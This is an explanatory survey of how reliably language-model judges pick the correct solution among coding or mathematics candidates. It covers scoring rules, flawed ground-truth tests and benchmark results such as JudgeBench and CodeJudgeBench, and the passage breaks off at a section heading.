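# How reliably language models judge which of two coding or mathematics solutions is correct, and how this depends on what they see

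## What is an LLM judge asked to do, and how is it marked?

In "LLM-as-a-judge", a large language model (LLM) is given a task with one or more answers and asked to score the answers or choose among them. Developers use the verdicts to rank and train other models, and to pick one answer from several attempts. Programming and mathematics are useful for studying these judges because researchers can often establish which answer is right without relying on the judge.

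A small programming problem might ask for the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers in a non-empty list of whole numbers. Here are two candidates, the solutions the judge is given.

Candidate A:

```python
def best_run(nums):
    best = current = 0
    for x in nums:
        current = max(0, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

Candidate B:

```python
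def best_run(nums):
    best = current = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The two programs return different results only when every number in the list is negative. On 4, −1, 2, both return 5. On −3, −1, −2, B returns the correct result, −1, but A returns 0 because it starts from 0, and no run in that list sums to 0.

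The prompt that gives a judge this choice can be very short. One prompt in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of paired answers, presents the instruction and both outputs and tells the judge to reply "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" with no explanation. Another tells the judge to write its own solution first, compare both candidates with it, and then give one of five verdicts, with a tie in the middle. This second prompt also mentions helpfulness, concision and creativity, but *JudgeBench* marks the verdict only on correctness, so a judge could lose marks by following the prompt. The coding prompt in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the paper measures, because it asks the judge to trace each program by hand on test cases, including edge cases, and to rate its correctness from 1 to 10.

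### Why anyone asks a model

A model can easily attempt the same problem many times, and its attempts differ. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is. If a model solves a given problem on 40% of its attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. But a user who wants one program still has to pick one of the four. Selection accuracy is how often the picked candidate is correct. Picking at random gives 40%. A good judge could do better, but no method can exceed 87%, because sometimes all four candidates are wrong.

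For problems with a short final answer, an alternative to using a judge is to take the answer that most attempts reach. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this majority vote fails where answers have no standard form to count, and it also discards correct answers that are rare. For programs, tests can show which solution is correct, if somebody has written them. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) describes writing a robust suite as "notoriously hard", since the inputs must obey the problem's constraints, reach the edge cases and separate correct logic from subtly flawed logic. Running thousands of programs also takes computing environments that someone must maintain, which is why *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coding pairs, studies judges that never execute the code. For proofs, the alternative is an expert. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck,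 Petrov and colleagues, 2025) needed 13 graders and four weeks to mark about 5,000 proofs.

### Pairs, scores and pools

Candidates A and B form a mixed pair, meaning two solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. Pairwise accuracy is the share of mixed pairs in which the judge prefers the correct solution, and guessing gives 50%. To build these pairs, researchers usually sample several solutions to each problem, check them, discard problems where all the solutions passed or all failed, and match a correct solution with an incorrect one for each remaining problem. Tan and colleagues take both solutions in a pair from the same model so that the judge cannot use differences in style as a clue. Because of the filtering, pairwise accuracy covers only problems that the solving model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and excludes those it always fails.

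An LLM judge can read both candidates in one prompt (pairwise judging) or score each one separately (pointwise judging), in which case the researcher compares the scores afterwards. Pointwise scores can tie, and papers differ in how they count ties. Buvanesh and colleagues use ranking error, the share of mixed pairs in which the incorrect candidate scores at least as high as the correct one, so a tie counts as a failure.

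A judge that is accurate on pairs can still often fail to pick the correct solution from a larger pool. Suppose one of eight candidate solutions is correct, and the judge prefers it to any given incorrect one 90% of the time. If the judge's errors were independent, the correct solution would win all seven comparisons with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

Papers often report a judge's consistency over repeated runs and its agreement with other judges alongside accuracy, but neither measures whether the judge is correct. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates both from the pairwise verdict and the pointwise score. A judge that prefers candidate A every time is perfectly consistent whether or not A is correct, and a second judge that makes the same mistakes agrees with it perfectly.

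### Where the right answer comes from

Researchers check each verdict against a label called the ground truth. This label comes from unit tests, a known final answer or an expert's marking, all of which are sometimes wrong.

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If every test list in the example contained a positive number, candidate A would pass the whole suite. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a program plausible if it passes a particular test suite, and correct only if it meets the requirement on its whole range of inputs. If A were labelled correct because it passed, it might be paired with a program that fails the tests. The judge would then lose a point for preferring the failing program, even though both are wrong.

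*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for faulty programs among 20,375 submissions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. An AI agent that saw only the problem statement and one human solution wrote new tests. A submission counted as faulty only if it failed on an input that the problem statement allows, and independent accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty submissions, or 2.9%, and five agents together exposed 906. These counts are minimums because the agents may have missed other faulty submissions.

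The tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, matter more here because both JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench take their coding labels from them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that LeetCode, the site that runs the full hidden suites, rejected 4 of 216 repaired programs (1.85%) that had passed the tests inherited from LiveCodeBench. It also cites an error rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs written from scratch. An error of a few per cent hardly matters when judges score 60%, but it matters a good deal when comparing two judges that both score above 95%.

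Gaps in tests are a worse problem in larger software projects. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a repair to the web framework Django whose tests check what `escape()` returns but never run `urlize()`, a function further along that processes web addresses. A small edit to the developer's own fix changed the program's behaviour, but the code still passed every test.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code repositories, are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so they reject correct solutions. Others check so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions pass. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task. OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found that at least 59.4%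 of the examined problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Checking against a reference program can also reject correct solutions. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developer's version.

When the final answer is known, the checker compares only the last line. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of flawed solutions that pass this check. One finds x = −5 when the correct value is x = 5, but the question asks for |x|. Another divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and happens to reach the correct answer. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the correct value appears with no derivation, after working that does not lead to it. How often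 flawed solutions pass depends on which model wrote them. Dekoninck and colleagues found that requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

Whether marking a lucky answer as correct is a labelling fault depends on what the judge is asked. Buvanesh and colleagues instruct their mathematics judge to grade only the final answer and give no credit for rigour, so a lucky answer is correct. If a judge is asked which solution is better, it may be right to object to bad reasoning and still be marked wrong. Human annotators also need a rule for which errors count. Those in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) look for skipped steps and misunderstood concepts, but may ignore minor slips that do not affect the answer.

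Answer checkers can also reject a correct answer because of how it is written. One response in a dataset by Tan and colleagues chose the right option in a multiple-choice question but failed the automatic check because it wrote "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII". They had a second model read the responses and dropped those where it disagreed with the automatic check.

Expert marking covers the whole argument, but experts miss errors. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about a tenth of their proofs, and the two agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had missed an error. Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too low, because a well-hidden error can fool both graders, who then agree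 on the wrong grade.

Graders also disagree about standards, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it (*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, 2026). In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct but only 66.7% on whether a solution contained incorrect logic. Some graders who marked a solution second had failed it because they did not know that a result it cited exists. Discussion removes some of these disagreements. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently marked more than 40% of the solutions and discussed every case where their marks differed by more than one point.

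### One set of verdicts, two accuracies

A judge may change its verdict just because the candidates have swapped places, which is called an order effect. Researchers therefore tend to show each pair twice, once in each order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines an inconsistency rate as how often the judge's preference between the two candidates changes when their order is swapped.

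Suppose a judge sees 100 mixed pairs in both orders.

| Verdicts over the two orders | Pairs | Correct verdicts | Pairs that count if both must be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right both times | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Changed with the order | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Jiang and colleagues average accuracy over the two orders and would report 75%, while Tan and colleagues count a pair as an error if the verdict changes with the order and would report 60%. The gap is half the share of pairs on which the judge changed its verdict. Readers can't work out that share from the average alone, so an average of 75% could mean a score anywhere from 50% to 75% under the stricter rule.

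The chance baseline also depends on the scoring rule. A judge that guesses at random for every verdict averages 50%, but it scores only 25% under the strict rule, which requires it to be right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first candidate also averages 50% but scores zero under the strict rule. Tan and colleagues nevertheless set the guessing baseline at 50%, which fits a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer in both orders. A strict score of 40% therefore need not mean that the judge does worse than chance.

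Papers also differ in how they treat ties. Jiang and colleagues forbid them for general-purpose judges. Tan and colleagues count one correct verdict plus one tie as correct, and two ties as an error. Comparing accuracies across papers requires checking these rules first.

### What the judge gets to see

The view is what the judge sees of a candidate. The fullest view in common use is the full response, which is the code or answer and any explanation the model wrote with it. The full response usually leaves out the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes before its final response.

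A researcher may show the judge only part of each response. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, compare showing the full response, the code alone, and the code without its comments. If candidate A's code had included the comment "an empty run counts as 0", that comment would have revealed the mistake, and a judge shown the code without comments would have to find it without that help.

A summary replaces the candidate with a description, often written by a model. Summaries are attractive for agents, which use tools over many steps and produce a long trajectory, the full record of their actions, tool outputs and messages. But a summary can omit the difference between two candidates. For example, "goes through the list once, keeping the best sum so far" describes A and B equally well, so no judge could use it to choose between them.

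A truncated version is the original text with one end cut off, and it matters which end. Two of the judges that Tan and colleagues tested could take in only 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had to shorten the responses. They cut from the beginning because many responses state their answer at the end. Cutting from the beginning would be a poor choice for the two programs above, because their last two lines are identical.

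Papers do not always state prominently what the judge sees. Buvanesh and colleagues showed the judge one model's final output for mathematics and only its code block for programming. For another model, which does not separate its reasoning from its answer, they gave the judge summaries that the model had written itself.

A judge can also receive material from outside the candidates, such as a reference solution or test results. One of Tan and colleagues' prompts instead requires the judge to write its own reference, which can contain the judge's misunderstanding of the problem. If the judge sees results from the same tests that define the ground truth, it can copy the label. Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to record which tests influenced the choice of a candidate and which they held back for the final assessment.

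### Correct now, or correct later

Buvanesh and colleagues use separate prompts for judging finished and unfinished solutions. For a finished solution, the judge rates correctness. For an unfinished one, it estimates the probability that the attempt will reach a correct answer if the model continues, given the tokens already spent and the tokens left. In this second prompt, they tell the judge that being incomplete is not a fault in itself, and ask whether any mistake so far is recoverable or fatal.

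The two questions need different ground truth. Candidate A is wrong whoever reads it, but an unfinished attempt has no fixed label, because its outcome depends on which model continues it, the remaining budget and chance. If seven of ten continuations from the same beginning reach a correct answer, the best forecast is 70%, and a judge that gave that forecast made no error in the three cases that failed. An attempt can also contain a clear mistake and still be likely to succeed, if the model continuing it tends to catch mistakes of that kind.

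Truncation blurs the distinction because the judge may see exactly the same text in two different situations. A researcher may have cut the end off a finished solution that already has a label, or a system may have stopped a model midway to decide whether to continue the attempt, in which case no ending exists yet.

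## How often do judges pick the correct program when they read both in full?

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, wrote all the candidate answers in JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues gave it contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench and competition mathematics problems from a similar collection, LiveBench. The usual filtering left 42 coding pairs and 56 mathematics pairs. The benchmark's other 252 pairs test general knowledge and logical reasoning. The researchers expected the pairs to be hard to judge because they thought a model that can't solve a problem consistently would also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

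These are some of the early scores, with a prompt that tells the judge to write its own solution first:

| Judge | Coding pairs | Mathematics pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 86% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 80% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 88% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 26% on code is about what random guessing would score, since JudgeBench requires a judge to pick the correct answer in both orders, and guessing does that only 25% of the time. The coding part has only 42 pairs, so a score of 60% has a standard error of nearly 8 points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are just two pairs apart.

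Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to test whether pairs are unfairly hard for the model that wrote them. Over all subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on GPT-4o's pairs and 45% on its own. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs than on its own (54% against 57%), so Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general, and especially for Claude.

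In 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on JudgeBench, so the benchmark can no longer show whether another model is a better judge. The same model scored 82% on the coding pairs they built themselves.

### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and had stronger models write the candidates, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

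- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge sees the problem and two programs.
- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and the candidates are two attempts to fix it.
- **Test writing (840 pairs).** The candidates are two test cases, each consisting of an input and the output that a model predicted for it. The inputs differ, and only one of the predicted outputs is right.

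The correctness labels come from unit tests for the first two tasks and from the outputs recorded in LiveCodeBench for the third. General-purpose judges get the JudgeBench prompt that has them write their own solution first. Scores are averaged over both presentation orders, so guessing gives 50%.

Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges. The 2025 version of their paper gives these scores, in per cent:

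| Judge | Code generation | Repair | Test writing | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |

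The top four are reasoning models and the bottom three are not. The number in a name like Qwen3-8B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. On code generation, Qwen3-8B beats two models nearly nine times its size by 12 to 14 points, even though both larger models were trained specifically to judge. Jiang and colleagues kept this as a main finding when they published the benchmark at the ACL conference in July 2026. The lead mostly disappears on test writing, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy is close to chance. The two larger models also derive from an older model, Llama 3.1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of a newer model.

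Test writing is probably the hardest task because the judge has no code to inspect. It gets a problem statement and two claimed outputs, and has to work out at least one of the outputs itself. In repair, the judge can start from the error message.

The paper also splits each task into easy, medium and hard pairs. A pair is "hard" if few of the top judges got it right, regardless of how difficult the programming problem is, so low scores on hard pairs are partly built in. On the hard code-generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 62%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, scores 37%, well below chance. A judge can only do that badly if it prefers the same wrong programs as the judges used to define the tier.

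### The model that wrote the code matters

On code generation, twelve judges that read the full responses pick the correct program an average of 79% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the programs, 69% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did and 65% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. No judge, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, gets above about 72% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs.

The three sets of pairs contain different problems, which can explain most of the gap in judges' accuracy. A pair exists only where the same model wrote both a correct and an incorrect program, and a stronger model fails on harder problems, probably with mistakes that are harder to spot. Jiang and colleagues instead suspect that judges react to coding style or formatting. They argue that correctness is objective, so a judge's accuracy shouldn't depend on the model that wrote the programs.

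Difficulty doesn't obviously explain why some judges gain more than others. QwQ-32B leads another reasoning judge, RM-R1-32B, by 15 points on Claude's programs but by only 1 point on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This is weak evidence for an effect of style, because judges' scores also get closer together when pairs are harder. Testing this properly would require programs from several models that attempt the same problems and make the same kinds of mistakes.

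Which model wrote the programs matters even more when the judge has to pick from a pool. Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs per problem, had the judge compare a correct one with each incorrect one, and counted a success only if the judge preferred the correct program every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 42% with its own. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who wants a model to choose among its own attempts.

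### Judges from 2026

Newer models have done much better, though on different tests. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among four programs written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems. The judge compared every pair, and the program with the most votes won. Sonnet 4.6 picked a passing program on 86.3% of the problems, compared with 76.0% for picking at random and 87.0% for a perfect judge.

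These figures look close because on most problems the result didn't depend on which program the judge picked. All four programs passed on 83 problems and, working back from the percentages, all four failed on 17. The other 31 problems had both passing and failing programs, and Sonnet 4.6 must have picked a passing one on 30 of them.

This figure is a selection accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the pairwise accuracies above, because the judge can choose correctly even if it gets one of the six comparisons per problem wrong. The problems date from early 2025, so a 2026 model may have been trained on them or on discussions of them. The sample is also small, at 31 problems. Still, a judge with only 80% pairwise accuracy would be unlikely to do this well.

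*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test with newer problems. It uses 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of USACO, the American computing olympiad for school students. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs. The judge sees one program at a time and has to accept or reject it. The official tests accept a third of the programs, so a judge that rejected all of them would score 67%.

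Claude Opus 4.8, working from the text alone, correctly judged 94.8% of the programs for the easier problems and 82.4% for the harder ones. The best score by any model on the harder problems was 90.8%. For each program they rejected, the judges also had to write a short script that generates an input on which the program fails, and the researchers ran these scripts. Opus 4.8 produced a valid failing input for 87.6% of the faulty programs for the harder problems.

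Opus 4.8 correctly rejected at least 87.6% of the faulty programs but was right only 82.4% of the time overall, so it must have wrongly rejected at least about 28% of the correct ones. A judge that rejects this many correct programs may do better than its score here suggests when it compares a correct program with a faulty one, because it only has to decide which looks worse.

### Programs that are almost right

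Candidate A in the first example fails only on lists of negative numbers, and one small change would fix it. A judge that traces it on a typical list will find no error.

Deng and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on faults of this kind using submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a programming site whose users can try to break each other's accepted programs. Of these submissions, 479 had failed the site's standard tests, and 1,046 had passed them but later failed on an input found by a user. Opus 4.8 rejected 85% of the first group and 76% of the second. Its success rate at producing a failing input was 77% for the first group and 67% for the second.

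However, a high rejection rate on the two groups from the Universal Online Judge doesn't prove much by itself, because every program in them is faulty and a judge can't lose points for false alarms. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model than Opus 4.8, rejected more of these programs than Opus 4.8 did, 87% of the first group and 88% of the second, but could produce a failing input for only 17% and 11% of them. On the USACO programs, some of which are correct, it scored 66% and 65%, no better than if it had rejected everything.

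When only one of the two programs is correct, general suspicion doesn't help the judge choose, because it applies to both. The judge has to find the fault, or at least notice that one program handles a case that the other doesn't.

### A study with accuracies below 50%

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), seven of the nine methods for pairwise judging of generated code score below 50%. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scores 49.3%, and the best method scores 54.7%.

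These numbers measure how often the judge agreed with human ratings, since nobody ran the programs. Two people with a reference answer scored each response from 1 to 5, considering its quality as well as whether it did what the instruction asked. The researchers averaged the two scores and called a pair a tie if the averages differed by less than half a point, a threshold they chose to make about a third of the pairs ties. The judge had three options (first, second or tie), so guessing gives 33%, and a judge that never declares a tie can't get much above 67%.

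The labels are also noisy near the threshold between a tie and a win. If one evaluator scores one response a single point higher than the other, and the second evaluator scores them equally, the pair is labeled as having a winner. A judge that calls it a tie is marked wrong, though it's hard to say that it made a mistake.

The judges were also old models. The strongest were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and DeepSeek-V2.5, and none was a reasoning model. The best-scoring method, G-Eval, asked GPT-4o to begin its reply with a verdict and cut the reply off after 20 tokens, too few to trace a program. The code also called functions from real software projects that the judges did not have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of about the same age, scored 58% on CodeJudgeBench's code-generation pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The two papers' results for models of that generation are therefore fairly consistent.

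Wang and colleagues also conclude that the judges are inconsistent when the candidates swap places, but their figures for this contradict each other. For code translation, their BatchEval method is right 65% of the time and reportedly keeps its verdict after a swap on only 21% of pairs. When a verdict changes, at most one of the two verdicts can be right, so if 79% of them changed, accuracy could not exceed 61%. The agreement column must measure something other than what Wang and colleagues describe.

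When the same models scored responses one at a time, their scores agreed reasonably well with the human scores, with correlations on code generation of 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V2.5. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, reports a correlation of 0.81 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and three human annotators, with large disagreements in 11% of cases. These correlations mostly reflect agreement about which responses are good and which are useless, so they are weak evidence of how well a model judges a close pair in which one program is subtly wrong.

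### Does writing correct code imply judging it well?

Tan and colleagues gave four models the JudgeBench problems to solve, and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. On the coding problems, every model was better at writing a correct program than at picking one:

| Model | Wrote a correct program | Picked the correct program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% |
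| GPT-4o | 74% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 26% |

Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, which applies to judging but not to solving. But the mathematics pairs are scored the same way, and there the models did better at judging than at solving. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% and judged 64%.

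Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. Mathematics is probably also easier to judge because a judge that solves the problem can look for the candidate with the same final answer. Writing its own correct program helps a judge much less, because two correct programs can look completely different, and the judge still has to work out what each candidate does without running it.

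Skill at writing solutions helps overall. Over all four subjects in JudgeBench, each model's score as a judge is close to its score as a solver, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on both. But the link is loose. On CodeJudgeBench, Claude 4 Opus averages 76.4%, below the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet at 79.9%. JURIST, the judge Qin and colleagues' paper is named after, has only 1.7 billion parameters, yet it picked a passing program on 90% of the problems where the choice mattered. The programs came from a far larger model that is presumably far better at writing them.

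Other researchers have tested judging on its own, with one program at a time. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark that, according to Deng and colleagues, covers both whether a program is correct and what kind of fault it has. *On the Effectiveness of LLM as a judge for Code Generation* asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions written by those models or by people. GPT-4-turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4o, judged best.

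### When the judge's own reasoning helps

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 models of three sizes judge the same pairs with and without reasoning, on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks. Comparing different models wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they usually differ in age and training too. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. The gains were small on questions of safety and knowledge, where reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy.

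The individual cases they read fit this pattern. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check steps or test whether a solution was self-consistent. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and it did harm when the judge considered things irrelevant to the question. The larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

The same pattern appears within one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which has a setting for how much it reasons. On JudgeBench's coding pairs it scored 83% at low effort, 93% at medium and 100% at high. On the mathematics pairs it scored 84%, 86% and 88%. The difference between low and high effort on code is only seven pairs, so the trend is believable but its size is uncertain.

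Telling an older model to reason in its reply helps less reliably. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own solution before judging, it got five more of the 56 mathematics pairs right and one fewer of the 42 coding pairs than when it answered with no explanation. This would make sense if the benefit came from matching final answers. To judge code, the model needs to trace the candidate programs carefully, and asking it to write another program doesn't make it do that.

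Reasoning also takes more tokens. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues used to develop their method, Qwen3-4B used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens when it reasoned. They trained a small network to predict which pairs were worth reasoning about. On pairs like those in the network's training data, this selective reasoning was as accurate as reasoning about every pair and used about half as many tokens.

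Training a reasoning model to judge has had mixed results. RM-R1-32B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with extra training as a judge, averaged 62.6% on CodeJudgeBench, against 67.7% for the original model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists largely of general human preferences and contains too little code. JURIST's training rewarded it for choosing programs that pass their tests, and gave more weight to the examples that helped it on newer and harder problems. It reached 84.7% on the 131 LiveCodeBench problems, against 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and judging them cost $0.23 with JURIST and $106 with Claude.

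## How often do judges pick the correct mathematical solution when they read both in full?

When a competition problem asks for a number, a judge can solve it and compare final answers, as the older judges probably did on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. If a problem asks for a proof, both solutions end with the statement to be proved, so the judge has to find a faulty step in one of them.

### Problems with a short answer

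Solving the problem first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested the judge Qwen3-30B-A3B on 19 competition problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, solves on some attempts but on fewer than 70% of them. Each problem had equal numbers of generated solutions with right and wrong final answers. The judge assessed each solution alone five times, and the majority verdict counted. It accepted 67% of the solutions with the right answer and about 44% of those with the wrong answer, the second figure being calculated from the reported precision.

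Two error rates describe a judge like this. False rejection is the share of correct solutions that it rejects (33% here), and false acceptance is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts (44%). Together they determine how well the same verdicts would do on mixed pairs. Suppose the judge prefers a candidate it accepts to one it rejects, and tosses a coin when both get the same verdict. One error in a pair then turns a certain win into a coin toss, and two errors turn it into a loss, so

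pairwise accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance + false rejection) / 2.

The formula gives about 62% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It only works if the two rates come from the same problems as the pairs, which they do here because each problem has as many right solutions as wrong ones.

A judge that accepts correct answers may still not have checked the working. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer alone. Three judges instructed to assess the reasoning accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, and 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Two of the three rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong. A single wrong number can look like a typing slip, so some of this leniency may be reasonable, but the changes barely affected the acceptance rates.

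The reasoning shown with a wrong answer can also make it more convincing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning leads weak judges to accept wrong answers, and that high-quality misleading reasoning still fools strong ones.

### A proof with one unjustified step

Here is a short proof that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3.

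1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 8.
3. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it isn't p, so 3 divides the product.
4. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, 24 divides p² − 1.

Every statement in this proof is true, but the "so" in line 2 is unjustified. The product of two even numbers is only guaranteed to be divisible by 4, as with 2 × 6 = 12. The missing reason is that p − 1 and p + 1 are *consecutive* even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4.

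A quick reader who asks whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong, and a reader who knows the missing fact may fill it in without noticing that it was left out. Trying examples won't expose the gap either, because 24 does divide p² − 1 for every prime above 3, whereas a faulty program fails on some input.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, describes a solution that derived its conclusion from two facts but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The paper attributes this to judges supplying missing premises themselves. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found such gaps, which it calls "unjustified compression", in 80 of 112 incorrect solutions to research-level mathematics problems.

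A judge can also reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on expert-labeled proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. The model was right about whether a proof was correct 88% of the time, but only 72% if it also had to name the first faulty step. So for about one proof in six, it correctly rejected the proof but identified the wrong step. The proofs came from GPT-4o, a much older model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models.

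### Pairs of proofs

Few recent studies report pairwise accuracy on proofs. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built 250 mixed pairs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The judges had to manage without that program. With a pair counting only if the judge was right in both orders, so that guessing on every verdict gives 25%, some of the scores were:

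| Judge | Right in both orders |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4% |

The last model specialises in writing Lean proofs. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn to produce valid proofs without learning to detect errors.

These pairs differ from natural ones in several ways. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or edited the incorrect proofs, while the correct ones came from a DeepSeek model, so differences in style may have helped or misled the judges. In 50 of the pairs, the incorrect "proof" is Python code, and the judge only has to notice that it isn't Lean. Many Lean errors are technical, such as using a natural number where the checker requires an integer, and wouldn't matter to a mathematician reading an ordinary proof.

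*Euston* (2026) uses 200 pairs of statements from research papers. In each pair, one statement is a corrupted version of the other. The judge sees no proof, so the test measures its knowledge of the mathematics more than its ability to follow an argument. The base model scored 48%, about the same as guessing, and training raised this to 64%. The trained model gave the two statements different verdicts on only 41% of the pairs, and it was right on 84% of those. Pairs where it gave both statements the same verdict counted as half right.

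### What grades for single proofs can show

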